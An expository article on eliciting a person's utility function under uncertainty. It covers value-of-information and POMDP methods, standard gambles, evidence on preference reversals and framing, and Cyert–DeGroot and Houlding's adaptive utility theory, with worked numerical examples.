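# Preference elicitation under uncertainty: value-of-information, POMDP and adaptive utility methods

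## Deciding for someone whose preferences are unknown

Preference elicitation is the process of finding out what a person values in order to make or recommend a decision on their behalf. A doctor does it before proposing a treatment, and a shopping site does a crude version when it asks a customer for a price range. Decision theorists represent what the person values with a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome so that the person prefers gambles with a higher expected value of those numbers. Because the system making the decision does not know this function, it begins with a probability distribution over the functions the person might have. It then asks questions, revises the distribution after each answer, and stops when the expected improvement in the decision is too small to justify another question.

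Boutilier (2002) pointed out in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* that the applications range from product websites to clinical decisions. Users' utility functions differ widely even when the rest of the problem stays the same. For example, a system can learn once how a disease progresses, but it has to learn what matters to each patient separately.

### Outcomes, decisions and expected utility

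An *outcome* is a way things may turn out for the person. A *decision* is one of the options open to the system, such as recommending a particular drug. Decisions rarely guarantee outcomes, so Boutilier writes Pr_d(s) for the probability that decision d leads to outcome s, and u(s) for the utility of that outcome, on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. The *expected utility* of d is the average of the utilities, weighted by the probabilities:

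EU(d, u) = Σ_s Pr_d(s) · u(s)

The best decision for a person with utility function u is the one with the highest expected utility.

The system needs to know how far apart the outcomes lie in utility as well as how the person ranks them, though a ranking alone may be far easier to get. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows why. A walker gives rain a probability of 0.6 and has to decide whether to take an umbrella. Suppose that staying dry with free hands has utility 10, staying dry while carrying an umbrella has 5, and getting wet has 0. Taking the umbrella is then worth 5 and leaving it is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is the same, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it is now the better choice.

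### The standard gamble

The usual way to measure those distances is to see what risks a person would take. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. She chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, with the odds varied until she is indifferent. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. This is because a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability p has expected utility p on that scale, so anything she likes equally well must also have utility p.

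This kind of choice, between a certain outcome and a lottery over the best and worst outcomes, is called a *standard gamble*, and medical researchers still use it. In *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place on ... Breast Reconstruction?* (Wang, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), an interviewer offers a woman either a good result for certain or a gamble with a 95% chance of an excellent result and a 5% chance of a poor one. If she takes the gamble, the interviewer offers it again at 90% and 10%, and keeps lowering the chance of an excellent result until she prefers the certain one. The interviewer then repeats the process for the next outcome. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* (Robinson, Breckons and colleagues, 2025) instead puts the whole series on one screen, as a list of eleven choices in steps of ten percentage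 points.

Both procedures look for the exact point of indifference, but a single question can ask for less. *2534 Lecture 3*, a set of course slides (Boutilier, 2011), distinguishes a question that asks for the indifference probability itself from a "bound" question, which fixes the probability and asks only whether the person prefers the certain outcome. A bound question is easier to answer, but its yes-or-no answer carries much less information because it only places the utility above or below the stated probability.

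### Why measuring everything is impractical, and usually unnecessary

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) explains why it is impractical in a real clinic to run the full procedure for every outcome and then compute the best decision. Its example is prenatal testing, where an outcome combines the type of test, the health of the fetus, a possible loss of the pregnancy, what the parents know, and the chance of a later pregnancy. After the combinations that never occur were removed, more than 70 outcomes remained, each of which would need its own series of gambles. The questions are also unpleasant and strange. A typical one asks whether the patient would take a pill that would cure a disabling condition with some probability and otherwise cause a painless death. People need training before they can answer, and they get tired. Even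 with training, a significant share of them contradict themselves. When Wang and colleagues interviewed 40 women about only nine health states, nine of the women had questions or concerns about the process and how long it took.

The easy alternative is to give everyone the same utility function. Clinicians have often done this, and Chajewska and colleagues attribute the recommendation of prenatal testing for all women over 35 to this practice, although in their model the best choice depended heavily on how a woman felt about miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome. People's answers to standard gambles vary a great deal. In the survey by Robinson and colleagues, 302 members of the British public valued three kinds of seizure at 0.52 to 0.61 on average, with standard deviations of 0.37 to 0.38. Answers spread evenly from 0 to 1 would have a standard deviation of only 0.29,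 so these must have bunched towards the two ends. Some of that spread probably comes from confusion about an unfamiliar task, but an average of 0.6 is still a poor guide to any one of these people's preferences.

The system needs to know the user's utility function only well enough to make a good decision. Boutilier observes that an optimal decision usually requires much less than full knowledge of the user's preferences. Some outcomes cannot occur in the case at hand, so their utilities are irrelevant. Others can occur, but their utilities would hardly affect the choice, and the system can leave them unknown if the burden of learning them outweighs the benefit. The remaining problem is to determine in advance which questions are worth asking.

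### Beliefs about a utility function

The system represents its uncertainty about the user's preferences as a *belief*, a probability distribution over the utility functions the user might have. The belief it holds before asking anything is the *prior*. A clinic can estimate a prior from records of earlier patients' utilities, as Chajewska and colleagues did. Given a belief, the system can average a decision's expected utility over the possible utility functions. This average is called *expected expected utility*. Because expected utility is linear in the utility function, the system needs only the mean utility of each outcome to compute it. Some methods use no prior and choose by minimax regret instead, taking the option whose worst possible shortfall is smallest.

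Averaging over the utility functions that one user might have assumes that these functions are *commensurable*, which requires the numbers to mean the same thing in each. Utilities measured by gambles have no natural zero or unit, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against comparing them between people. Two travellers may give identical answers about the three holidays, even though one would love to go to Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least. The same difficulty arises between one user's possible functions. Setting the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1 for every possible user gives the system numbers it can average, but only by stipulating that the worst outcome is equally bad for all these possible users and the best equally good. Boutilier acknowledges the difficulty in a footnote and suggests that readers troubled by it think of utility as money.

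After each answer, the system updates its belief by *Bayes' rule*. It multiplies the prior weight of each utility function by the probability that a user with that function would give that answer, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The *response model* specifies these probabilities for every possible answer. In the simplest response model, users always answer correctly.

### One question about two treatments

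In a simple example, a patient's illness can end in one of three ways. The best outcome has utility 1, the worst has utility 0, and an intermediate outcome, such as survival with a lasting disability, has an unknown utility u. The system's prior for u is uniform between 0 and 1. Treatment A always leads to the intermediate outcome. Treatment B leads to the best outcome with probability 0.6 and the worst with probability 0.4.

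If the system has to choose immediately, treatment A is worth the mean of u, which is 0.5, and treatment B is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so the system chooses B.

Suppose instead that it can first ask whether u is at least 0.6. In the form of a standard gamble, the patient hears: "Would you rather have the intermediate outcome for certain than a 60% chance of the best and a 40% chance of the worst?" She says yes with probability 0.4, since 40% of the prior lies above 0.6. Bayes' rule then removes everything below 0.6 and leaves u uniform between 0.6 and 1, with a mean of 0.8. Treatment A is now worth 0.8 and the system switches to it. With probability 0.6 she says no. The belief is then uniform between 0 and 0.6, A is worth only 0.3, and the system stays with B at 0.6. The expected value of asking first and deciding afterwards is therefore

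0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.68

The *value of information* of a question is the expected improvement in the decision from hearing the answer before deciding. Here it is 0.68 − 0.60 = 0.08.

Boutilier also counts the cost of asking a question, which includes the mental effort of answering, the time taken and the computation, all expressed in the same units as utility. At a cost of 0.05 the system should ask, because it nets 0.63 instead of 0.60. At a cost of 0.10 it should prescribe B without asking, because asking would net only 0.58. One unit is the difference in utility between the worst outcome and the best, so how large these costs are depends on the outcomes. An ordinary question costs far less than 0.05 if the worst outcome is death, but three questions may already be too many if the outcomes are a good film and a dull one.

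After the patient answers the first question, no further question could improve the choice, including the rest of the interviewer's gambles. A yes means that A is at least as good as B for her and a no means that B is better, so her exact utility no longer matters. Knowing u precisely from the start would be worth no more than this one answer, because a system with that knowledge would pick A whenever u exceeded 0.6 and B otherwise, and its average utility over the prior would again be 0.68.

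The question is most valuable when its threshold is 0.6, because that is where the two treatments tie. Asking whether u is at least 0.1 has no value, because the answer cannot change the decision. A yes would raise the mean of u only to 0.55 and a no would lower it to 0.05, so treatment B wins either way. A threshold of 0.3 gives a value of 0.035, and a threshold of 0.5 gives 0.075, slightly below the maximum. The 0.5 question splits the prior exactly in half, so it has the highest *information gain*, or expected fall in uncertainty, of any yes-or-no question about u. A system that maximised information gain would therefore ask about 0.5 and sometimes prescribe the wrong treatment. Chajewska and colleagues proved more generally that, when the system treats the utilities of different outcomes as independent, the most valuable threshold for an outcome is always one at which two candidate strategies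 do equally well.

The example makes the method look better than it is in one way. The gamble in the question is treatment B and the certain outcome is treatment A, so the system is just asking the patient which treatment she wants. With 70 outcomes and strategies that branch on test results, no single gamble matches the decision, and it may take several answers to change the best choice. A system that uses *myopic questioning*, choosing each question as if it were the last one before the decision, may then calculate that no single question has value and so ask none, even if several together would help.

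### Questions as actions

Planning a whole sequence of questions requires a model of acting over time under uncertainty. The standard model is the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduce it with the example of a robot that has to find its way around an office building, where its movements sometimes fail and corridor junctions can look alike.

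Their smallest example is a row of four squares with the goal in the third. The other three look alike, and the robot knows it is in one of them, so it gives each a probability of one third. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and a wall at either end stops it. After the move it does not see the goal, so the probabilities for the four squares become 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45, because a robot that began in the second square would most likely have reached the goal. These new probabilities contain everything from the robot's past that is relevant to what it should do next.

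The *state* in a POMDP is the true situation, which the robot cannot see directly. *Actions* may change the state and bring rewards or costs, and *observations* are the noisy signals that follow them. The probability distribution over states is the *belief state*, and a *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every belief state. Elicitation fits the same mould:

| Part of the POMDP | Robot in a corridor | System advising a patient |
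|---|---|---|
| State | The robot's position | The patient's utility function |
| Actions | Moves | Questions and final decisions |
| Observations | What the square looks like | Answers |
| Belief state | Probabilities of the positions | Probabilities of the utility functions |
| Policy | Where to move, given the belief | Whether to ask, what to ask, or which treatment to give |

In the two-treatment example with a penalty of 0.05 for asking, the best policy is to ask about 0.6, then give A after a yes and B after a no. As Kaelbling and colleagues emphasise, the model does not distinguish between actions that gather information and actions that get things done. For example, a robot loses time when it stops to ask the way and learns about the route when it walks into a dead end. The system therefore needs no separate rule for when to stop asking. It compares the best question with the best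 decision and stops when the decision has the higher expected value.

### Two assumptions

One large difference between the table's columns is that the robot's position changes when it moves, whereas the utility function in Boutilier's formulation never changes. The first assumption to check is therefore that u exists and stays fixed. A person has a utility function of the required kind only if her preferences satisfy four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. First, she must be able to compare any two options. Second, her preferences must not run in circles. Third, for any intermediate outcome, some lottery between a better and a worse one must be exactly as good. Fourth, adding the same chance of some other outcome to both of two options must not change which she prefers. If the third condition fails, the patient may have no point of indifference, and then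 there is no u for the system to learn.

The hospital data offer at most weak evidence on whether u stays fixed. Among patients of normal weight, Wang and colleagues found that women asked before their first operation gave reconstruction from their own tissue a median rating of 57 out of 100, while those asked after it gave a median of 48. The two groups were different women, only a dozen in all, and the standard gamble showed no such difference.

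The second assumption is that answers report u correctly, or with errors of a known kind. Boutilier assigns each type of question a fixed rate of false yeses and false noes, 3% in the experiments. But Chajewska and colleagues note that people answer less reliably the closer a question is to their point of indifference. Errors near that point do little harm in the treatment decision, because a patient with u = 0.61 who mistakenly says no receives B instead of A and loses only 0.01.

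Systematic errors do more harm than random ones. Wakker and Stiggelbout, in *Explaining Distortions in Utility Elicitation through the Rank-dependent Model for Risky Choices*, call the standard gamble the accepted "gold standard" of medical utility measurement but argue that it overestimates the utilities of impaired health. A patient whose true u is 0.4 might then say yes at 0.6 and receive a treatment worth 0.2 less to her than the alternative, while the system records her answer as an improvement. The system could correct for this bias if it knew its size. But Chajewska and colleagues also report that different elicitation techniques give very different results for the same person, and that the final number depends on the order in which the interviewer presents the probabilities. A response model can treat some of this variation as noise around a true value. But there may be no true value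 if the patient forms her preference while answering, so that she reaches a different one working down from 0.9 than working up from 0.1.

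## Measured utilities and the evidence against them, 1944 to 1999

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the theory behind the standard gamble. Decision analysts, who advise clients on large and risky choices, turned the theory into an interview. They assumed that the client already had a utility function and that any sound method of asking would recover it. From the 1950s, economists, psychologists and medical researchers tested that assumption and repeatedly found that people's answers changed with the method.

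### Interviewing for a whole utility function

Machina's *Choice Under Uncertainty* describes the *fractile method*, a common interview for eliciting preferences about money. The interviewer assigns a utility of 0 to $0 and 1 to a large sum, say $1,000. He then asks the client what guaranteed sum she would find exactly as good as an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. If she says $400, then $400 has utility ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. Next he offers an even chance of $400 or nothing, and if she values that at $150, then $150 has utility 0.25. She might value an even chance of $1,000 or $400 at $670, which then has utility 0.75. Three answers locate the quarters of the scale, seven locate the eighths, and the interviewer draws a curve through the points. This client's curve flattens as the sums grow, which means she is averse to risk. She would accept $400 in place of a gamble that pays $500 on average.

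The standard gamble holds the outcome fixed and varies the probability. The fractile method does the opposite, and it also builds each question from earlier answers, so if the client should have said $450 at the start, the later points are wrong too.

Most outcomes differ in more than money. *The Comparability and Reliability of Five Health-State Valuation Methods* (Krabbe, Essink-Bot and Bonsel, 1997) describes health using the EuroQol classification, which grades mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety on three levels each. This gives 3⁵ = 243 possible states. The best and worst states anchor the scale, which leaves 241 utilities to measure.

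Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) became the standard guide to avoiding this work. If the five dimensions contribute separately, the utility of a state x is a weighted sum:

u(x) = k₁u₁(x₁) + k₂u₂(x₂) + … + k₅u₅(x₅)

Each uᵢ runs from 0 at the worst level of its dimension to 1 at the best, and the weights kᵢ add up to 1. The interviewer now needs only nine numbers instead of 241: the utilities of five middle levels and four weights (the fifth weight follows from the others). He can find k₄, the weight of pain, with a standard gamble on the state that has no pain and the worst level of everything else, because the utility of that state is k₄.

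The weighted sum is correct only if the person cares about the odds on each dimension separately. Suppose one gamble offers an even chance of having neither pain nor anxiety or having both severely, and another offers an even chance of severe pain alone or severe anxiety alone. The chance of pain is the same in both gambles, and so is the chance of anxiety. A person with an additive utility function is therefore indifferent between them, but someone who could bear either affliction and not the two together will prefer the second gamble. Keeney and Raiffa covered many such cases with a weaker condition, under which her attitude to gambles on one dimension does not depend on the level of the other. For two dimensions the formula becomes

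u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂

and the interviewer has to measure only one more number. Another solution is to keep the attributes that interact together in one term. In this way Chajewska and colleagues wrote the utility function for prenatal testing as a sum of smaller functions and reduced its more than 70 utilities to 27 parameters.

Analysts could also ask about whole states and work out the weights afterwards. Froberg and Kane (1989), in *Methodology for measuring health-state preferences-I*, recommended a version of this approach in which judges rate complete descriptions and a statistical model infers how much each attribute contributed. Analysts can use the same ratings to test whether the judges combine attributes in the way the formula assumes. But Froberg and Kane also reported that researchers had not agreed, 45 years after von Neumann and Morgenstern, on which methods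 were scientifically adequate.

### Certain outcomes and the wording of a choice

All these interviews assume that mixing two options with the same chance of some third outcome leaves the preference between them unchanged. Machina reports a test of this condition by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979). They offered people a choice between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% of them chose the certain sum. They also offered the same options with both chances of winning cut to a quarter, a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000, and 65% chose the chance of 4,000.

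No utility function fits both majority choices. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first choice requires U(3,000) > 0.8 × U(4,000). The second requires 0.25 × U(3,000) < 0.2 × U(4,000), and dividing by 0.25 gives U(3,000) < 0.8 × U(4,000). Kahneman and Tversky named this pattern the *certainty effect*, in which people give extra weight to an outcome they are sure to get.

In a standard gamble, a patient who gives extra weight to certainty will demand a higher chance of the best outcome before she gives up the certain one, so the interviewer will record too high a utility for the certain outcome. The fractile method has a related fault. It should produce the same utility curve whichever probability the interviewer uses throughout, but Machina cites several studies in which gambles with a higher chance of winning produced higher curves. Two analysts would therefore infer different utility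 functions for the same client if one used chances of 3/4 and the other used chances of 1/4.

Wording can change people's choices even when the probabilities stay the same. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman (1981), a disease threatened 600 people. One programme would certainly save 200, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone. 72% chose the certain programme. A second group read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. 400 people would die under the first, and the second offered a one-third chance that nobody would die. In this group, 78% chose the risky programme. Psychologists call this a *framing effect*. Machina cites similar results for medical treatments described by survival rates or by death rates, so a clinic cannot prevent framing effects just by making sure its descriptions are true.

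Framing can also cost people money. Tversky and Kahneman asked subjects to make two choices, one between gains and one between losses. Most (84%) preferred a certain gain of $240 to a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a certain loss of $750. Together, the two popular options give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two unpopular options give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether the gamble wins or loses. When the experimenters showed people the combined gambles, everyone chose the better one. An interviewer who elicits preferences piece by piece and adds them up may therefore recommend a combination that the client would reject if shown it whole.

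### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

A person whose utilities do not follow the expected-utility formula might still rank her options consistently. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed that even the ranking can depend on the type of question. They paired bets of nearly equal average value. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs were $3.95 and $3.94.

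In the first experiment, 173 students picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and stated the lowest price they would sell each for. Anyone with a single ranking of the bets would put the higher price on the one they had chosen, but 127 of the students put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. They rated their preferences just as strong in the pairs where they reversed themselves as in the others, so they had not been choosing at random between bets they liked equally.

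In the second experiment, students stated the most they would pay for a bet instead of a selling price. The third used real money. A roulette wheel set an offer for each bet, and the student sold the bet if the offer was at least his stated price and played it otherwise. Under this rule a student does best to state what the bet is worth to him, because a higher price can only lose him offers he would have liked to accept. The experimenter explained this at length, ran practice rounds, and let each student revise his choices and prices twice. The rates below are calculated from Lichtenstein and Slovic's figures.

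| Participants | Prices | Stakes | Chose the safer bet, then priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, then priced the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | Selling | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 66 | Buying | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 14 | Selling | Real | 56% | 11% |

Careless answers would produce some reversals in both directions. Lichtenstein and Slovic therefore tested a model in which each student has a true preference but sometimes reports the opposite, with one error rate when choosing and another when pricing. Let p be the probability that the student truly prefers the safer bet. To fit the data from the three experiments, p(1 − p) would have to equal 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270, but it can never exceed 0.25. A system that treats every answer as the truth plus random error of this kind is therefore using a model that failed in all three experiments.

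Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute this to people using different mental shortcuts for the two tasks. When people set a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually not far enough. When they choose between two bets, they have no such starting point and can compare the bets feature by feature. The second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this. Students chose the safer bet more often when the long shot carried the larger loss (a correlation of 0.82), but the size of the loss had no such effect on their prices. The relative size of the prizes affected their prices (0.55) but not their choices (−0.03).

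The experimenters then interviewed 11 of the 14 students who had played for money and pressed them to resolve the conflict. Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of one interview, with a student who had chosen the safer bet all three times. He had finally priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. In principle, an experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550, let him exchange it for the safer bet he preferred, buy that back for 400, and start again with a gain of 150 points. Of the 11 students, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three only after hearing how such a scheme would take their points. The other two insisted that their original answers reflected their true feelings.

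Economists were reluctant to accept the result. The experiments by Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, were openly "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". According to Machina, they controlled for weak incentives, bargaining habits, the effect of money won earlier in the session and indifference. Grether and Plott expected the reversals to disappear but found them in both experiments. By then Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, had found the same pattern among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, who were staking their own money.

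Theorists in the 1980s offered a subtler defence. They pointed out that the roulette-wheel rule makes honest answers the best ones to give only for people who satisfy the mixing condition, and the certainty effect had already shown that many people do not. Someone with one consistent ranking could therefore give the typical "reversed" answers. Cox and Epstein (1989), in *Preference Reversals Without the Independence Axiom*, ran experiments that did not depend on the condition, and a substantial share of the answers still contradicted each other. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, traced most reversals to a failure of *procedure invariance*, the principle that equivalent ways of asking should produce the same order. The main problem was that people overpriced long shots. When an elicited price and a choice disagree about a long shot, the price is therefore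 more likely to be wrong.

### One health state, several utilities

Medical researchers needed utilities to compare treatments, and they measured them with the standard gamble, the *time trade-off* and rating scales. In the time trade-off, a person says how many years in good health would be as good as, say, ten years in an impaired state. If the answer is six, the state scores 0.6. On a rating scale, people mark where a state falls between the worst and best health they can imagine.

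Krabbe and colleagues asked 104 students to value the same 13 health states by these and other methods. One state involved severe anxiety, severe difficulty with usual activities, and some problems with mobility, self-care and pain. On a scale from 0 to 100, its average value was 64.5 by standard gamble, 61.0 by time trade-off and 24.6 by rating scale. The methods produced fairly similar rankings, with the same mild states near the top and the same severe state at the bottom. They differed mainly in the distances between states.

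A simple mathematical transformation brought the average ratings close to the other two sets of values. An analyst who knows which method produced a set of averages can therefore correct for much of the difference, but correcting one patient's answer is harder. Krabbe and colleagues also found the rating scale the most reliable method, even though it disagreed most with the others, so a patient can give consistent ratings that don't show what she would risk for better health.

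Training does not remove the disagreement either. Read, Quinn and Berwick (1984) questioned 67 physicians who had just attended a lecture and a workshop on utility theory. The physicians valued outcomes of heart surgery highest by standard gamble, lower by time trade-off and lowest by rating scale. Their ratings also implied that the effects of angina and length of survival interacted, but their standard gambles showed no clear interaction. An analyst could therefore have accepted or rejected an additive formula for the same physicians, depending on the method used.

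The measured utility can change even within a single method, depending on how the interviewer searches for the point of indifference. Wang and colleagues used *titration*, lowering the chance of an excellent result step by step. *Ping-pong* alternates between high and low chances and approaches the point of indifference from both sides. In *The Effect of Search Procedures on Utility Elicitations*, Lenert, Cher and colleagues (1998) randomly assigned healthy volunteers to one of two computer programs that differed only in search procedure. The volunteers valued life with severe anaemia and an enlarged spleen, and life with chronic bone pain, both of which Gaucher's disease can cause. Titration produced average utilities 0.10 to 0.15 higher than ping-pong. The standard gamble and the time trade-off also gave different results, so the average for a single health state could vary by as much as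 0.28 across methods and search procedures.

A shift of that size can change which treatment a patient receives. In the two-treatment example, where the threshold was 0.6, a woman might settle on 0.52 by ping-pong but 0.64 by titration, so her prescription would depend on which software the clinic used. Lenert and colleagues repeated the measurements in the second and third weeks, and the results of the two procedures did not converge.

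### Constructed or discovered

Slovic and other psychologists concluded from such results that people often have no ready-made preference to report, and instead assemble one while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. This is called a *constructed preference*. Lenert and colleagues similarly suggested that elicitation might create the utilities it is supposed to measure.

On this view, a system that updates its belief after each answer may become increasingly certain about something that its own questions produced. The value of information can then be negative. In the treatment example, the expected gain from asking whether the intermediate outcome is worth at least 0.6 is 0.08. Suppose the patient still says yes 40% of the time, but only because of how the question is put, and her answer is unrelated to how she would actually fare. The system then prescribes treatment A,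 worth 0.5 on average, in 40% of cases and treatment B, worth 0.6, in the rest. Its average result is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.56, compared with 0.60 from prescribing B without asking.

Those who hold this view think advisers should still ask clients about their preferences, but in a way that helps them form preferences they can stand by. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite a 1999 paper by John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade, who observed that people often choose badly because they work with objectives they would not, on reflection, consider the most important. An adviser can first help the client list what matters to her, then ask about the same trade-off in several ways and show her where her answers conflict. This takes longer than asking about a few well-chosen gambles, and somebody still has to decide when she has reflected enough.

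Charles Plott, who had set out with David Grether to discredit preference reversals, later proposed the *discovered preference hypothesis*. According to this hypothesis, people have stable preferences but act on them poorly in unfamiliar situations, and practice, feedback and real incentives bring their behaviour into line. If this is right, a client's early answers are mostly noise, and an interviewer should train the client, make the consequences as real as possible, and give more weight to later answers.

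There is some evidence for this from markets, which give people both incentives and feedback. Collins and James (2015) credit Cox and Grether's market study, *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1996), with reducing the number of reversals. In earlier market experiments that Machina cites, the reversals became milder but persisted. Fewer reversals would not settle the question, because traders who watch a market price may copy it.

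Reflection alone seems to do less than practice. The statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, once violated the mixing condition and decided on reflection that he had made a mistake. But Machina reports three studies in which people read arguments for and against the theory after making such choices. In each study, at most half of those who changed their minds moved towards the theory. In one of them, the diagram that most people found clearest also led to the most violations.

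Lenert and colleagues' procedures did not converge, which counts against Plott's discovered preference hypothesis, though not decisively. Their volunteers were healthy and never had to live with the consequences of their answers, so they had repetition without the incentives and feedback that Plott considered essential. Researchers returned to repeated questioning in the 2020s. Even if Plott is right, his hypothesis helps little with the decisions for which clinics most want utilities. A trader can make the same kind of bet fifty times in an afternoon, but a woman deciding about prenatal testing may face that choice only once or twice, and she learns what an outcome is like only after it has happened.

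## Adaptive utility: people who are unsure what they want, from 1975

In 1975 the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed *adaptive utility*, a theory of people who learn what they like by experience. Cyert and DeGroot (1987) point out in *Adaptive Utility* that standard decision theory lets new information change a person's probabilities but not her utilities. Their theory lets it change both. The utility function depends on an unknown parameter θ (theta), and each value of θ stands for one complete set of tastes. The person starts with a probability for each value, tries something, and revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule. She doesn't need to measure her enjoyment exactly, because she learns something just by noticing that a meal was better or worse than she expected.

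The theory attracted little further work until a doctoral thesis at Durham University, Houlding (2008), *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, examined its foundations. Houlding calls θ the person's "state of mind" and defines the adaptive utility of a reward r as its average utility over the possible states of mind:

au(r) = E_θ[u(r | θ)] = Σ_θ P(θ) · u(r | θ)

Adaptive utility takes the same kind of average as expected expected utility, but the person herself is uncertain about her utilities, not only the system that advises her. *Adaptive utility elicitation*, a method that Chajewska and colleagues published in 2000, has a similar name but assumes that the patient already knows her utilities and adapts only the questions.

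### An apple or a banana

Houlding's main example is a woman buying fruit for lunch. She has eaten many apples but never a banana. Suppose an apple is worth 0.6 to her. She thinks a banana would be worth 0.9 with probability 0.4 and 0.2 otherwise, so its adaptive utility is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. If she is buying only one lunch, she should choose the apple.

If she is going to buy several lunches, she can eat a banana at the first to learn which fruit she prefers, and eat that fruit from then on. There is a 0.4 probability that she prefers the banana, which is then worth 0.9. Otherwise she prefers the apple, worth 0.6. Each later lunch is therefore worth 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72 on average.

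| Number of lunches | Apple every time | Banana first, then the better fruit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.92 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 6.96 |

The first banana lowers her expected enjoyment by 0.12 at that lunch, but what she learns from it raises her expected enjoyment by 0.12 at every later lunch. Over two lunches she breaks even, and with three she should try the banana at the first. If she has an apple first and a banana second, her expected total is only 1.80, because she has one lunch fewer in which to use what she learns. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, describe such trials as an investment in information about one's own preferences.

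For a single decision, adaptive utility leads to the same choice as the classical theory. A woman who knew that her utility for bananas was exactly 0.48 would also buy the apple. The two women differ only over a series of lunches, because the one who knows her taste has nothing to learn and should eat apples every time.

This matters for anyone who elicits utilities with standard gambles. Both women would be indifferent between a banana and a 48% chance of the best outcome, so both would give the same answer. An interviewer who recorded 0.48 and stopped there would give the first woman bad advice about a week of lunches. He would also have to ask how sure she was, and he could not use further gambles about bananas to learn what she does not yet know herself.

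Houlding also allows for misleading experiences, since the banana may have been unripe. If one tasting in five gives the wrong impression and she has three lunches ahead, trying the banana is worth 1.795, even if she reconsiders after each lunch, while apples are worth 1.80. She now needs at least four lunches to justify trying the banana.

### Experiments with a machine

*Sequential adaptive utility decision making for system failure correction* (Houlding and Coolen, 2007) applied the theory to engineering, where a company may not know how much a breakdown will harm it. In one of the thesis's examples, the owner of an unreliable machine can replace it in any of three periods. Replacing it lowers her utility by 1.5 units if she does it in the first period, 1.0 in the second and 0.5 in the third. Keeping the old machine lowers her utility by about 0.51 units per period on average, but she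 is unsure how much its failures will bother her.

If she could learn nothing, her best plan would be to replace the machine at once at a cost of 1.50, because every other plan would cost at least 1.51. But a period with the old machine will show her whether the failures are better or worse than she expected. Her best plan is therefore to keep the machine for the first period, replace it in the second if the failures are worse, and otherwise keep it to the end, at an expected cost of 1.42.

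Cyert and DeGroot had solved only problems with two decisions. Houlding gives a method for any number of decisions, which works backwards from the last one. It has to cover every combination of past choices, their results and what the person has learned about their own tastes. These combinations multiply so fast that he limited his engineering examples to three decisions, and he considers this growth the greatest obstacle to using the theory in practice.

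### Information that arrives anyway

Trying something new is worth a sacrifice only if the person learns something from it that she would not otherwise learn. Suppose the shop gives every customer a free slice of banana after the first lunch. The woman should then buy the apple first, since she will discover her taste for bananas from the free slice. Her expected utility over the two lunches is 0.60 + 0.72 = 1.32.

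Cyert and DeGroot wrote that the prospect of learning can change the best first decision even when that decision doesn't affect what the person learns. Houlding believes they were mistaken. The free slice seems to support him, but his argument requires the first choice to leave all the later choices open. Suppose the shop also sells apples for both days in advance, at a discount worth 0.05. If no slice were coming, the woman should accept, because accepting gives her 1.25 and refusing gives her 1.20. Knowing that she will get the slice raises the value of refusing to 1.32, so she should refuse. The prospect of the slice changes her best first decision even though she can't influence what she will learn from it, so Cyert and DeGroot were right about cases of this kind.

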